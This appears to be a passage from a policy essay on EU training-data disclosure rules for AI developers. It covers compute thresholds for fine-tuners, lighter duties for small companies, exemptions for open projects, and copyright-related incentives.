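Under the same guidelines, a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the fine-tuner can't determine or estimate the original amount, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. Reaching that limit with a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly 800 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuners use. Alibaba's purchasing model, with about 3 billion active parameters and 100 billion tokens of added data, would be well under the limit even after ten passes over the data.

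This spares small companies from an impossible task, but a customer such as a hospital that buys a fine-tuned model may get no summary of the added data, and has to find the base model's summary itself. A contract could solve part of this problem by requiring the fine-tuner to record its own data and identify the base model.

### Lighter duties

The EU's shorter domain list for small companies saves them little work. Once a program has counted the text from each domain, listing three million names takes hardly more work than listing a thousand. But the shorter list deprives readers of most of the information. Small companies would benefit more from relief on work that people have to do by hand, such as checking licences or answering questions from rightsholders.

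For fully open projects, a regulator could accept the published corpus and a searchable index in place of most of the form. The project would have to identify the exact version with a hash and also cover post-training data. It should still provide a short description for readers who can't process terabytes of text. This would avoid duplicated work without reducing what anyone can find out.

Extending that exemption to every model with public weights would be a mistake, because it would reward large companies for publishing weights while keeping their data sources secret.

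Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by, for example, ruling out the higher damages for wilful infringement if a developer published its sources promptly and removed works on request. The rule would have to cover only sources that the developer had good reason to think were lawful, or it would protect companies that knowingly used pirated books. Authors could still reasonably object that it would do nothing about models already trained on their books.

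Requiring closed developers to name their datasets too would probably help open projects more than any exemption. Claimants could then identify the companies that used Books3 or a similar collection, including those that would not have disclosed it voluntarily. Open projects would still face lawsuits over their own data, but publishing a list would no longer make them easier to sue than closed developers.
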